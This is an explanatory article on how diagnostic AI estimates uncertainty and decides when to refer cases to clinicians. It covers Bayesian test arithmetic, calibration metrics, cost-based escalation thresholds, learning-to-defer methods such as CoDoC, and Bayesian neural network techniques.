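# Uncertainty in Diagnostic AI: Bayesian Estimates, Reasoning-Model Confidence and Referral to Clinicians

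## Probability, calibration and abstention in diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or an image, and returns one or more diseases that could explain it. Some of its answers will be wrong, and the software is safer if it can identify which ones are likely to be, because a clinician can then review those cases before anyone acts on the answers.

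Suppose a woman gets a positive result on a routine screening test. A diagnostic system that receives this result can answer by giving a diagnosis, ask for more information such as a second test, or escalate by passing the case to a clinician for review, with or without a provisional answer. A system abstains when it withholds its own diagnosis. A flag marks a case whose answer is too uncertain to accept without review. Abstaining and escalating usually go together, but a badly designed system could abstain without passing the case to a clinician.

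*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype, tested on simulated patients, that uses a single rule to decide whether to answer, ask another question or abstain. The program keeps a running probability for every disease on its list. After a short warm-up, it answers as soon as the leading disease passes a threshold. Until then, it asks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should on average narrow the list most. If it reaches its question limit with no disease past the threshold, it abstains. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a low one suits quick triage but dangerous conditions need a higher one.

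### From a test result to a probability

The woman's chance of having the disease after a positive result depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of people like her who have the disease, and it serves as her prior probability, her chance of having the disease before the test. Sensitivity is the chance that someone with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the chance that someone without it tests negative. Suppose the prevalence is 1%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 95%.

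Now imagine 10,000 women in her position. The disease affects 100 of them, and the test detects 90. The other 9,900 are healthy, but the test comes back positive in 5% of them, which makes 495 false alarms. So 585 women get a positive result and 90 of those are ill, or about 15%. That figure is the posterior probability, the probability of disease after combining the evidence with the prior. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula:

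posterior = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

= 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15

If the system had to answer after one positive test, the more probable answer would be that the patient is healthy, with 85% confidence. Few doctors would send her home on that basis, since missing the disease would be much worse than running a second test. Bayes' rule also gives the value of that second test. The calculation is easiest in odds, as Heckerman (2023) sets out in *Heckerthoughts*: the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the result occurs in sick people as in healthy people. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99 after one positive test and 324 to 99 after two, a probability of about 77%. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If the same harmless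 antibody triggers both, the second result adds very little information, and a system that multiplies by 18 again will be far too confident.

The probability that a positive result is correct depends as much on the prior, or how common the disease is among the people tested, as on the test. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid tests for the COVID-19 virus, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 98%. A positive result is correct 2.0% of the time when 0.05% of people carry the virus, and 81.6% of the time when 10% do. A diagnostic system that uses one hospital's prior at another can therefore go wrong even if it has accurate figures for the test's sensitivity and specificity. This is one form of distribution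 shift, a difference between the patients or equipment a model was developed with and those it is used with.

Doctors are not a reliable check on this arithmetic. Hefter and colleagues cite earlier research in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast-cancer version of the problem. In their own online study, 30 physicians and 56 students answered eight such problems and rated their certainty after each. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly. When answers were weighted by certainty, the physicians did not score statistically significantly better than the students. Both groups averaged below zero, meaning that their confident errors outweighed their confident correct answers. The physician sample was small, but the finding agrees with decades of earlier work.

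### The early programs

Programs have done this arithmetic for doctors for more than fifty years. In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues used Bayes' rule to weigh seven causes of acute abdominal pain, with probabilities counted from real patients. In their 1971 trial on 304 emergency admissions, the program's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. At Stanford, MYCIN recommended antibiotics for severe infections and attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each of its rules. Heckerman later showed that these factors behave almost exactly like a rescaled likelihood ratio λ, given by (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). By this formula, the woman's positive test has a certainty factor of 0.89, although her probability of disease is 15%, because the factor measures how much the evidence changes the probability and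 leaves out how probable the disease was before the test. Pathfinder, which Heckerman helped to build in the 1980s, used probabilities instead. It covered more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. Non-specialists in this field disagree with experts as much as half the time, according to his dissertation *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019).

These programs were accurate but not widely used. MYCIN never entered clinical practice because of legal worries and because typing in a patient's data took 30 minutes (*Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*). De Dombal's program took five minutes, which was still too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day (Hasman, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*). It also worked less well at other hospitals, because hospitals differed in which patients they received and in what their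 doctors meant by the same term. Pathfinder did better commercially and led to a company, Intellipath. Even so, Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical diagnostic decision support systems* that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use.

Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the interface was the bottleneck and the underlying reasoning was sound. That is probably most of the explanation, but Hasman adds overconfidence as another part. In a study of residents treating fractures, they were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases. A doctor who feels that sure has no reason to open the program, however easy it is to use.

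### Classifiers and language models

One of the two main kinds of diagnostic system today is the classifier, which learns from labelled cases and outputs a number for each disease on a fixed list. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, trained one on the vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients to predict sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. Each number is meant to be the probability that the patient has the disease, but this has to be tested, because software can make any set of scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

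Given a description of a case, a language model may write a reasoning chain, the step-by-step text that comes before its final answer, and then name a disease. This largely removes the data-entry problem that made the early programs fail, because a doctor or patient can just describe what is wrong. But an answer of "pneumonia" doesn't include a probability, and as Gao and colleagues point out, a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance call for very different decisions. The model does compute probabilities internally, but they are for the next word, so they depend on phrasing as well as on medicine. Even if a model assigns nearly all its probability to a heart attack, it may divide that probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Researchers therefore have to get a confidence level in another way, such as asking the model to state one, which is called its verbalised confidence.

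### Two sources of uncertainty

A diagnostic system's uncertainty can come from the case or from gaps in what the system has learned. Uncertainty that comes from the case is called aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* strictly defines it as the uncertainty that would remain for the best possible model after unlimited training examples. One cause is a lead that disconnects during a heart tracing. Part of the signal is then missing, and neither a model nor a cardiologist can recover it from that tracing.

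Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more or better training data could reduce. Suppose a model trained only on adults' electrocardiograms is given a newborn's. The recording is clean and a pediatric cardiologist would read it easily, but the model may misread it because normal electrocardiograms look different at that age. Estimating this kind of uncertainty takes additional methods, such as training several models and checking where their predictions differ.

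The two cases call for different actions. With the loose electrode, the sensible step is to ask for more information and repeat the recording. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* identifies more data sources or a more reliable test as the remedy for aleatoric uncertainty. Sending the same broken tracing to a clinician helps only if the clinician can get better data. The newborn's case should be escalated immediately, because someone else already knows the answer. Yet most clinical systems merge both kinds of uncertainty into one confidence score, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, so the clinician cannot tell a hard case from a gap in the model's training.

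In practice, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear than their definitions suggest. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* gives a chest X-ray submitted with a question about a knee injury as an example of epistemic uncertainty. That is doubtful under the strict definition, because no amount of training would reveal a knee in a picture of a chest, though the model may not have learned that it should refuse the question. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a review of 30 studies, notes that the two types also share causes and remedies. Noisy data make it harder to learn a good model, and collecting more data can help fill in missing values.

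### Calibration and error discrimination

Whatever its source, a confidence score is useful only if it bears some relation to being right. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

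ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on how wide the bins are, and within a bin overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the model's confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that outputs 50% every time scores 0.25. The score improves both when confidence is better calibrated and when it separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, so a poor score alone cannot be used to tell which of the two is deficient.

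Error discrimination is only how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical papers more often report an AUROC for disease, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A high AUROC for disease does not guarantee a high AUROC for errors.

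Two further measures apply when a system can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Neither is very informative alone. A system that answers one easy case in a hundred and gets it right has a selective accuracy of 100% but is useless. Kesmen and colleagues therefore also report a harmonic mean of the two, which would be about 2% for this system with equal weights.

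### Why calibration alone cannot support flagging

A model that assigns 90% confidence to every case but is right on only 70 out of 100 is overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20. Changing every 90% to 70% makes the model perfectly calibrated and reduces its ECE to zero. But this doesn't help a clinician who has time to review half the cases decide which half to review, because every case has the same confidence and any threshold flags all of them or none.

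Another model is also right on 70 of 100 cases, but it gives 90% confidence to 50 cases, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. Its ECE is also zero. Referring the less confident half to a clinician sends them 25 of the 30 errors, whereas referring a random half would send about 15. The table adds a model that ranks the cases in the same order but reports inflated confidence.

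| Confidence attached (each model is right on 70 of 100 cases) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for errors | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 70% (random choice) |
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 70% (random choice) |
| 90% on one half, 50% on the other | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 90% |
| 99% on one half, 95% on the other | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 90% |

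The model in the bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, but it supports flagging as well as the best of them if the threshold is set between 95% and 99%. Finding that threshold requires a set of cases with known answers, because the model's confidence values are misleading. For example, a hospital that set the threshold at 90% would review no cases. Flagging therefore requires error discrimination, and calibration is also needed to choose a threshold from the confidence values alone.

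Gao and colleagues got results very close to the constant model's when they tested two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on past records of the same 660 patients. They asked whether the patient had a given disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and converted the models' scores for the two letters into a probability, which always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. For sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, the ECE was 0.07, slightly better than the classifier's 0.09. (The prevalence and the range suggest an ECE nearer 0.10, which would still be close to the classifier's.) The mean AUROC for disease was 0.499, no better than chance. Because every probability was below one half, the implied answer was always "no" and the errors were exactly the sick patients, so the AUROC for errors was the same.

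The ECE of the language models' scores rose to between 0.18 and 0.25 for arrhythmia, which had a prevalence of 16%, and heart failure, which had a prevalence of 11%. The scores had barely changed, and ECE rose because these diseases were rarer than sepsis. Someone comparing ECE on sepsis alone would therefore have preferred the language models to the classifier. Newer models have long since surpassed both language models, so the result is weak evidence of how a current system would perform.

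## When a case should go to a clinician: costs and thresholds

A confidence score with good error discrimination ranks cases sensibly for review, but it doesn't determine how many to escalate. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much a review costs. Under decision theory, a case should be escalated if a review has a lower expected cost than any answer the system could give by itself. The expected cost of an action is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

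### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 5, a clinician's review costs 2 and a correct answer costs nothing. The unit doesn't matter, because only the ratios affect the rule. Suppose also that the system's probabilities are calibrated and that it gives a patient a probability p of having the disease. The expected costs are then:

- 100p for answering "healthy"
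- 5(1 − p) for answering "ill"
- 2 for a review, if the reviewer is always right

Without a reviewer, the system should answer "ill" whenever 5(1 − p) is less than 100p, that is, when p is above 4.8%. If a reviewer is available, review has a lower expected cost than answering "healthy" when p is above 2%, and a lower expected cost than answering "ill" when p is below 60%. The system should therefore escalate cases between 2% and 60% and answer the rest itself. The woman in the previous section had a 15% chance of disease after one positive test. Telling her she is healthy has an expected cost of 15, telling her she is ill costs about 4.2, and a review costs 2. After a second positive test her probability is 77%, and the system should answer "ill" without a review because the expected cost of that answer has fallen to about 1.2.

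Engineers and doctors arrived at this rule separately. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct answers to design a character-recognition machine, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates the rule for a penalty of 1 per error and c per rejection. The system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for a review, c is 2/10, or 0.2, and the system needs at least 80% confidence to answer. One threshold is enough when all errors have the same penalty. In the medical example the penalties differ, so the system needs 98% confidence to answer "healthy" and only 60% to answer "ill".

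Pauker and Kassirer derived the medical version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. In referral, a clinician's review takes the place of the test. If no test is available, the two thresholds merge into one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B is 100 and H is 5, the threshold is 1/21, the same 4.8% as above.

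### How the reviewer's errors change the threshold

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the clinician detects 90% of the sick patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones, and that the clinician's decision is final. A review then costs 2, plus 100 for each sick patient the clinician misses and 5 for each healthy patient the clinician wrongly calls ill:

2 + 0.10 × 100p + 0.05 × 5(1 − p) = 2.25 + 9.75p

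Setting this equal to the cost of each answer gives the new limits. In general, with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

lower limit = (review + (1 − Sp) × false alarm) / (Se × miss + (1 − Sp) × false alarm) = 2.25/90.25 ≈ 0.025

upper limit = (Sp × false alarm − review) / (Sp × false alarm + (1 − Se) × miss) = 2.75/14.75 ≈ 0.19

| Reviewer | Cost of a review | Escalate between |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 2% and 60% |
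| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 2 | 2.5% and 19% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 2 | 3.1% and 10% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 4 | 4.7% and 5.1% |

The upper limit falls furthest. For a patient with a 40% chance of disease, the expected cost is 3 for answering "ill" and 2 for a perfect review, but 6.2 for a review by the 90% clinician, because one sick patient in ten would go home untreated. Even if the review itself cost nothing, it would not help this patient. If the clinician found nothing, the probability of disease would fall from 40% to 6.6%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold for answering "ill", so no finding should change the decision.

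The right threshold therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the model. A hospital that moves its reviews from specialists to junior doctors should narrow the band, even if the software stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the clinician is equally accurate on every case. This probably overstates the clinician's accuracy on the cases a system refers, which tend to be hard for people too. The calculation also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. If a model outputs 1% for patients whose real chance of disease is 4%, it will clear patients whom a clinician should have reviewed.

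### Risk-coverage curves and limited capacity

Hospitals often know how many reviews they can staff long before they agree on how heavily to weigh a missed disease. They can use a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes with the share of cases the system answers (the "coverage"). The hospital sorts past cases from most to least confident, lets the system answer only the most confident share, and plots the error rate on those cases (the "risk", or one minus selective accuracy) against coverage. For the previous section's model, with 90% confidence on half its cases and 50% on the rest, the error rate falls from 30% at full coverage to 10% at half coverage. The curve is flat for a model with the same confidence on every case.

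Review capacity then determines which point on the curve a department can use. A department that receives 1,000 cases a day and can review 100 has to let the system decide the other 900, which is 90% coverage, and the curve gives the error rate it must accept. If that rate is too high, the department needs more reviewers or a better model, since referring more cases would only send clinicians work they have no time for. On a day with unusually many hard cases, a fixed threshold produces more than 100 referrals, while a fixed quota of 100 leaves unreviewed some cases that the system would normally have referred.

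An ordinary risk-coverage curve counts every error equally. When errors have unequal costs, a hospital short of reviewers should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save. This has the same effect as raising the cost of a review until the band is narrow enough. As the last row of the table shows, scarce reviews should go to patients with a probability near 5%, where answering "healthy" and answering "ill" have about the same expected cost. If a review costs more than about 4.05, no case is worth reviewing.

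Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, use an accuracy-rejection curve, which gives the same information but shows accuracy instead of errors and the share escalated instead of coverage. Their system uses a language model to find spinal disorders in written scan reports and escalates the cases whose probability is closest to 50%. They leave the threshold to "operational constraints and/or risk appetite". The area under their best curve is 0.997 out of a possible 1, but about 95% of the answers in their data are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 0.95.

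### Three rules for escalating

A system can refer the patients most likely to be ill, those it is least certain about, or those for whom a clinician is likely to do better than the system. These three rules can select entirely different patients, though people often treat them as the same. The table applies the costs above to a clinician with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Probability of disease | Cost of the system's best answer | Cost of a review | Rule that puts this patient first |
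|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 10.1 | Most likely to be ill |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.1 | Least certain |
| 5% | 4.8 | 2.7 | Clinician likely to do better |

Only the patient at 5% gains from a review. The patient at 80% needs a doctor for treatment, but a second opinion does more harm than good because it might wrongly cancel that treatment. Escalating by risk makes sense for getting the sickest people seen quickly, but it does little to catch the system's errors, because the patients the system misses are among those it rated as low risk.

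Chow's rule refers a case to a clinician when the model is too uncertain about it. This works well if all mistakes do about the same harm and the clinician is equally good at every case. It fails when the clinician can't judge the case any better than the software, as with the heart tracing from a disconnected lead. It can also fail when the model is 95% confident about a kind of case that specialists almost never get wrong, because a rule based only on the model's uncertainty wouldn't refer the case to them.

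### Learning to defer

Comparing the model with the clinician requires an estimate of how likely the clinician is to be right about a particular case. Methods for "learning to defer" estimate this from the clinician's past decisions. In this literature, deferring means escalating a case and letting the clinician's decision stand.

Mozannar and Sontag start from training cases that each include the information about the case, the true diagnosis and what the expert decided. They train a classifier, which names a diagnosis, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. The quantity to minimise is the error rate of the whole system: the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. They prove that the best possible rule is to defer if

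highest probability of any diagnosis ≤ probability that the expert is right about this case

The system should refer a case when it is 90% confident if the expert gets 95% of such cases right, and keep a case when it is 60% confident if the expert gets only 55% right. The formula can account for review costs by adding a charge for each referral.

A computer can't easily minimise that error rate directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add one output to the network, "defer", alongside the possible diagnoses, and train it on a smoother loss:

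loss = −log q(true diagnosis) − [expert was right] × log q(defer)

Here q is the probability the network assigns to an output, and the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the network towards the true diagnosis on every case, and also towards deferring on cases the expert got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best rule above.

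A simpler method is to train a classifier as usual, train another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare their confidence. This also reaches the best rule with unlimited data, but a small model may use up its limited capacity on cases that the expert handles well anyway. In simulated data with two groups, one of which the expert classified as well as possible, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training. The gain appeared only when they set the training to ignore the diagnosis on cases the expert got right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, joint training with 2,000 images reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate models. On a set of tweets, the difference was only half a point.

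Joint training therefore helps most when data or model capacity is limited, as it often is in medicine. But nearly all the experts in these tests were simulated, including those for chest X-rays. The experiments are good evidence that the mathematics works, but they provide little evidence about whether real clinicians' errors are regular enough to predict.

### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain the diagnostic software it buys, because regulators approve a fixed version and the manufacturer owns the code. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, does not change the diagnostic model and learns only which of the model's scores to trust. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues first described CoDoC in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*,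 and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023.

For each past case CoDoC needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up. It doesn't use the images, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, point out. The fitting then goes as follows:

1. Choose the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease".
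2. Estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of clinician's opinion and true diagnosis, smoothing the results so that a few unusual cases don't dominate.
3. Calculate, at each score, how much better or worse the clinician does than the model. A setting between 0 and 1 fixes how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinician does better. These usually lie in the middle of the range.
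5. Choose the amount of smoothing that works best on a separate set of cases.

An older method tries different pairs of thresholds and keeps the best. With few cancers in the data, many pairs perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the older method and smoothing gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but smoothing did better with little. CoDoC also doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses the actual outcomes of patients with each score instead of treating the score as a probability.

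Their main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle the result.

| UK mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
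| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no loss of detected cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure matches their count of readings, which fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The false-positive figure looks slightly high, since the table above shows false alarms falling from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about a fifth. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

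The tuberculosis results were more mixed but perhaps more useful. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, where chest X-rays are used to decide who gets a laboratory test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. It did not significantly improve the two strongest, both of which were much better than the radiologists. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten ranges of scores for deferral and fitted them on the test data, which gave the method an unfair advantage. There was still almost nothing to gain, because the scores didn't separate out any group of cases that the radiologists read substantially better. A hospital can run this check on its old records before it buys a deferral system.

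All of this research is retrospective, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call it "purely theoretical". The researchers combined old scores with old readings, so no patient's care changed. They also assumed that clinicians would read deferred cases as they had before, but clinicians who know that the easy cases have been removed may read differently.

Strong and colleagues later extended deferral to language models and gave the reviewer written guidance with each case. They tested this on 20 biomedical researchers who were not spinal specialists. Their system escalates cases by uncertainty alone, without estimating whether the reviewer will do better than the model. The section on clinical validation covers studies of selective mammogram reading, which have taken deferral further in breast screening.

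### Scarce data, changing clinicians and disputed costs

Learning to defer requires a clinician's decision and a reliable diagnosis for the same case, and few data sets have both. Mozannar and Sontag tested a workaround on photographs labelled by crowdworkers. They had human labels for only a small part of the images, so they trained a model to predict where people go wrong and used its predictions for the rest. The combined system classified 96.3% of images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a simulated average person alone. The simpler method with separate models was right on 95.1%, so that method's only benefit was to save the person work.

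In screening studies, the main limit on comparing clinicians with a model is the small number of sick patients. One of the American tests of CoDoC used 7,074 breast exams, but only about 30 of them showed cancer, so the difference between the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and the model's 86.7% comes from three women. The radiologists also affected which cancers were counted, because a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Most women whose cancers the radiologist missed would not have had a biopsy in that time and would have been recorded as healthy. This probably explains much of the gap between the 96.7% sensitivity there and the 62.7% of first readers in the UK, where follow-up lasted 39 months. Such records overstate clinicians' sensitivity, so a deferral rule fitted to them will refer too many cases to clinicians.

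Clinicians also differ from one another, and a department's staff changes. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK readers whose opinions it had not used in training, and it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every one. This is encouraging, but those readers all worked in one national programme with common standards, and moving to another country is a harder test. The same model was less accurate on patients from a new American centre. After the researchers refitted the deferral rule on local cases, CoDoC beat both the model and the radiologists. In later theoretical work, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses a limited budget for consulting several experts.

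An improvement on average can still leave some groups worse off. Among women over 70 in the UK data, the model had much lower specificity than the readers. CoDoC deferred more of these cases and recovered much of the loss, but it didn't do better than the reader alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. Pairing it with a simulated expert whose gap was only 3 points, using separately trained models, increased the gap to 45 points.

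The costs are the hardest part to settle, because more data won't resolve a disagreement about values. Even the assumption that a correct diagnosis has no cost is open to question. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease has a cost of 95, a detected and treated one still has a cost of 15, and an unnecessary intervention has a cost of 5, which makes the treatment threshold 5.9% instead of 4.8%. Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the model, a patient who gives those harms twice the weight has twice the threshold. In the worked example with the fallible reviewer, halving the cost of a missed disease moves the escalation band from 2.5–19% to 5–28%.

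One response is to ask doctors how many patients, at most, they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* accepts that the answers are subjective and recommends plotting a system's benefit over a range of answers, as a "decision curve". The UK mammogram results show why a range is needed. Compared with double reading, the CoDoC setting that finds more cancers detects about one extra cancer for every 18 extra false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, as in the worked example, that setting is just worth using on accuracy alone. A screening programme that would accept only ten extra false alarms per extra cancer should choose the other setting.

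## Bayesian estimates of what a diagnostic model does not know

The thresholds in the previous section take the model's probability as given. An ordinary neural network computes that probability from one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, although many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian methods predict with many plausible sets and average the results. If the predictions for a patient differ widely, the training data did not determine the answer, so the spread estimates epistemic uncertainty.

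Versions of the model trained only on adults' electrocardiograms will agree on most adults even when their weights differ, because thousands of labelled recordings push them towards the same answers. The training data does not determine their answers for a newborn, which might range from 10% to 90%. A single network would report one number from that range, and nobody could tell that another training run would have produced a different one.

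### Averaging over sets of weights

Bayes' rule applies to weights in the same way as to diseases. The prior is a distribution over the weights before training, usually one that favours small values. The evidence is the training data D, and the posterior p(θ | D) is the probability of each set of weights θ given that data. For a new patient with image x, the probability of diagnosis y is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

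This is an average in which sets that fit the data better count for more. Suppose there were only three possible sets, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they gave the patient 90%, 80% and 10% chances of disease, respectively. The average is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02, or 71%. A network that used only the most probable set would report 90%.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. A fairly small image classifier has about 21 million weights, and trying just two values for each would take 2 to the power of 21 million predictions. The posterior has no usable formula either, because scaling it to add up to 1 requires another integral over all the weights. Researchers therefore draw a small number S of plausible sets and take a plain average:

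p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ)

Ordinary training corresponds to S = 1. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* that training with a standard penalty on large weights finds the single most probable set of weights. Such a network can express aleatoric uncertainty by giving a probability near 50%, but it cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty, because it has no second prediction to compare with the first.

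### Where the sets of weights come from

Monte Carlo dropout gets Bayesian estimates of uncertainty from a network that already exists. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on gives approximate samples from a posterior, since each random selection acts as a slightly different set of weights. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran each photograph of a retina through such a network many times, took the mean as the prediction and used the standard deviation as the uncertainty. For one diseased eye, every run gave 1.0, so the standard deviation was 0. Another photograph had a mean of 0.36 and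 a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classed it as healthy. A third had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classed it as diseased.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The trained networks have different weights but all fit the data. Researchers average their predictions as they would with weights sampled from a posterior, although a deep ensemble doesn't calculate one.

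Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close as possible. In the commonest version each weight has its own normal distribution, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. It maximises

average of log p(D | θ) under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left-hand term is higher when q favors weights that fit the training data. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior, and subtracting it stops q from shrinking to a single set of weights. Because of the simplification, q does not capture how weights depend on each other.

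The Laplace method also uses a normal distribution but fits it after ordinary training. It centres the distribution on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where changing them does less to worsen the model's fit to the data. Developers often apply it only to the last layer to keep the calculation manageable.

| Method | Extra work in training | Work for each patient |
|---|---|---|
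| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | One run per sample, typically 5 to 30 |
| Deep ensemble | A full training run for each extra member | One run per member |
| Variational inference | About twice as many numbers to learn | One run per sample |
| Laplace | One calculation of how sharply the fit worsens | One run per sample |

All four give a list of probabilities for each patient. The extra runs take little time for one image, but the total becomes substantial in a screening programme. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports that dropout sampling left training time unchanged but multiplied the theoretical running time by the number of samples. Averaging the samples improved the diagnostic performance of three standard networks by 1.4% to 2.2%.

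### Two patients with the same 50%

The average alone doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but entropy can. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probability p it is, in bits,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit at 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5% or 95%, and zero at complete certainty. The total uncertainty for a patient is the entropy of the average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

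entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

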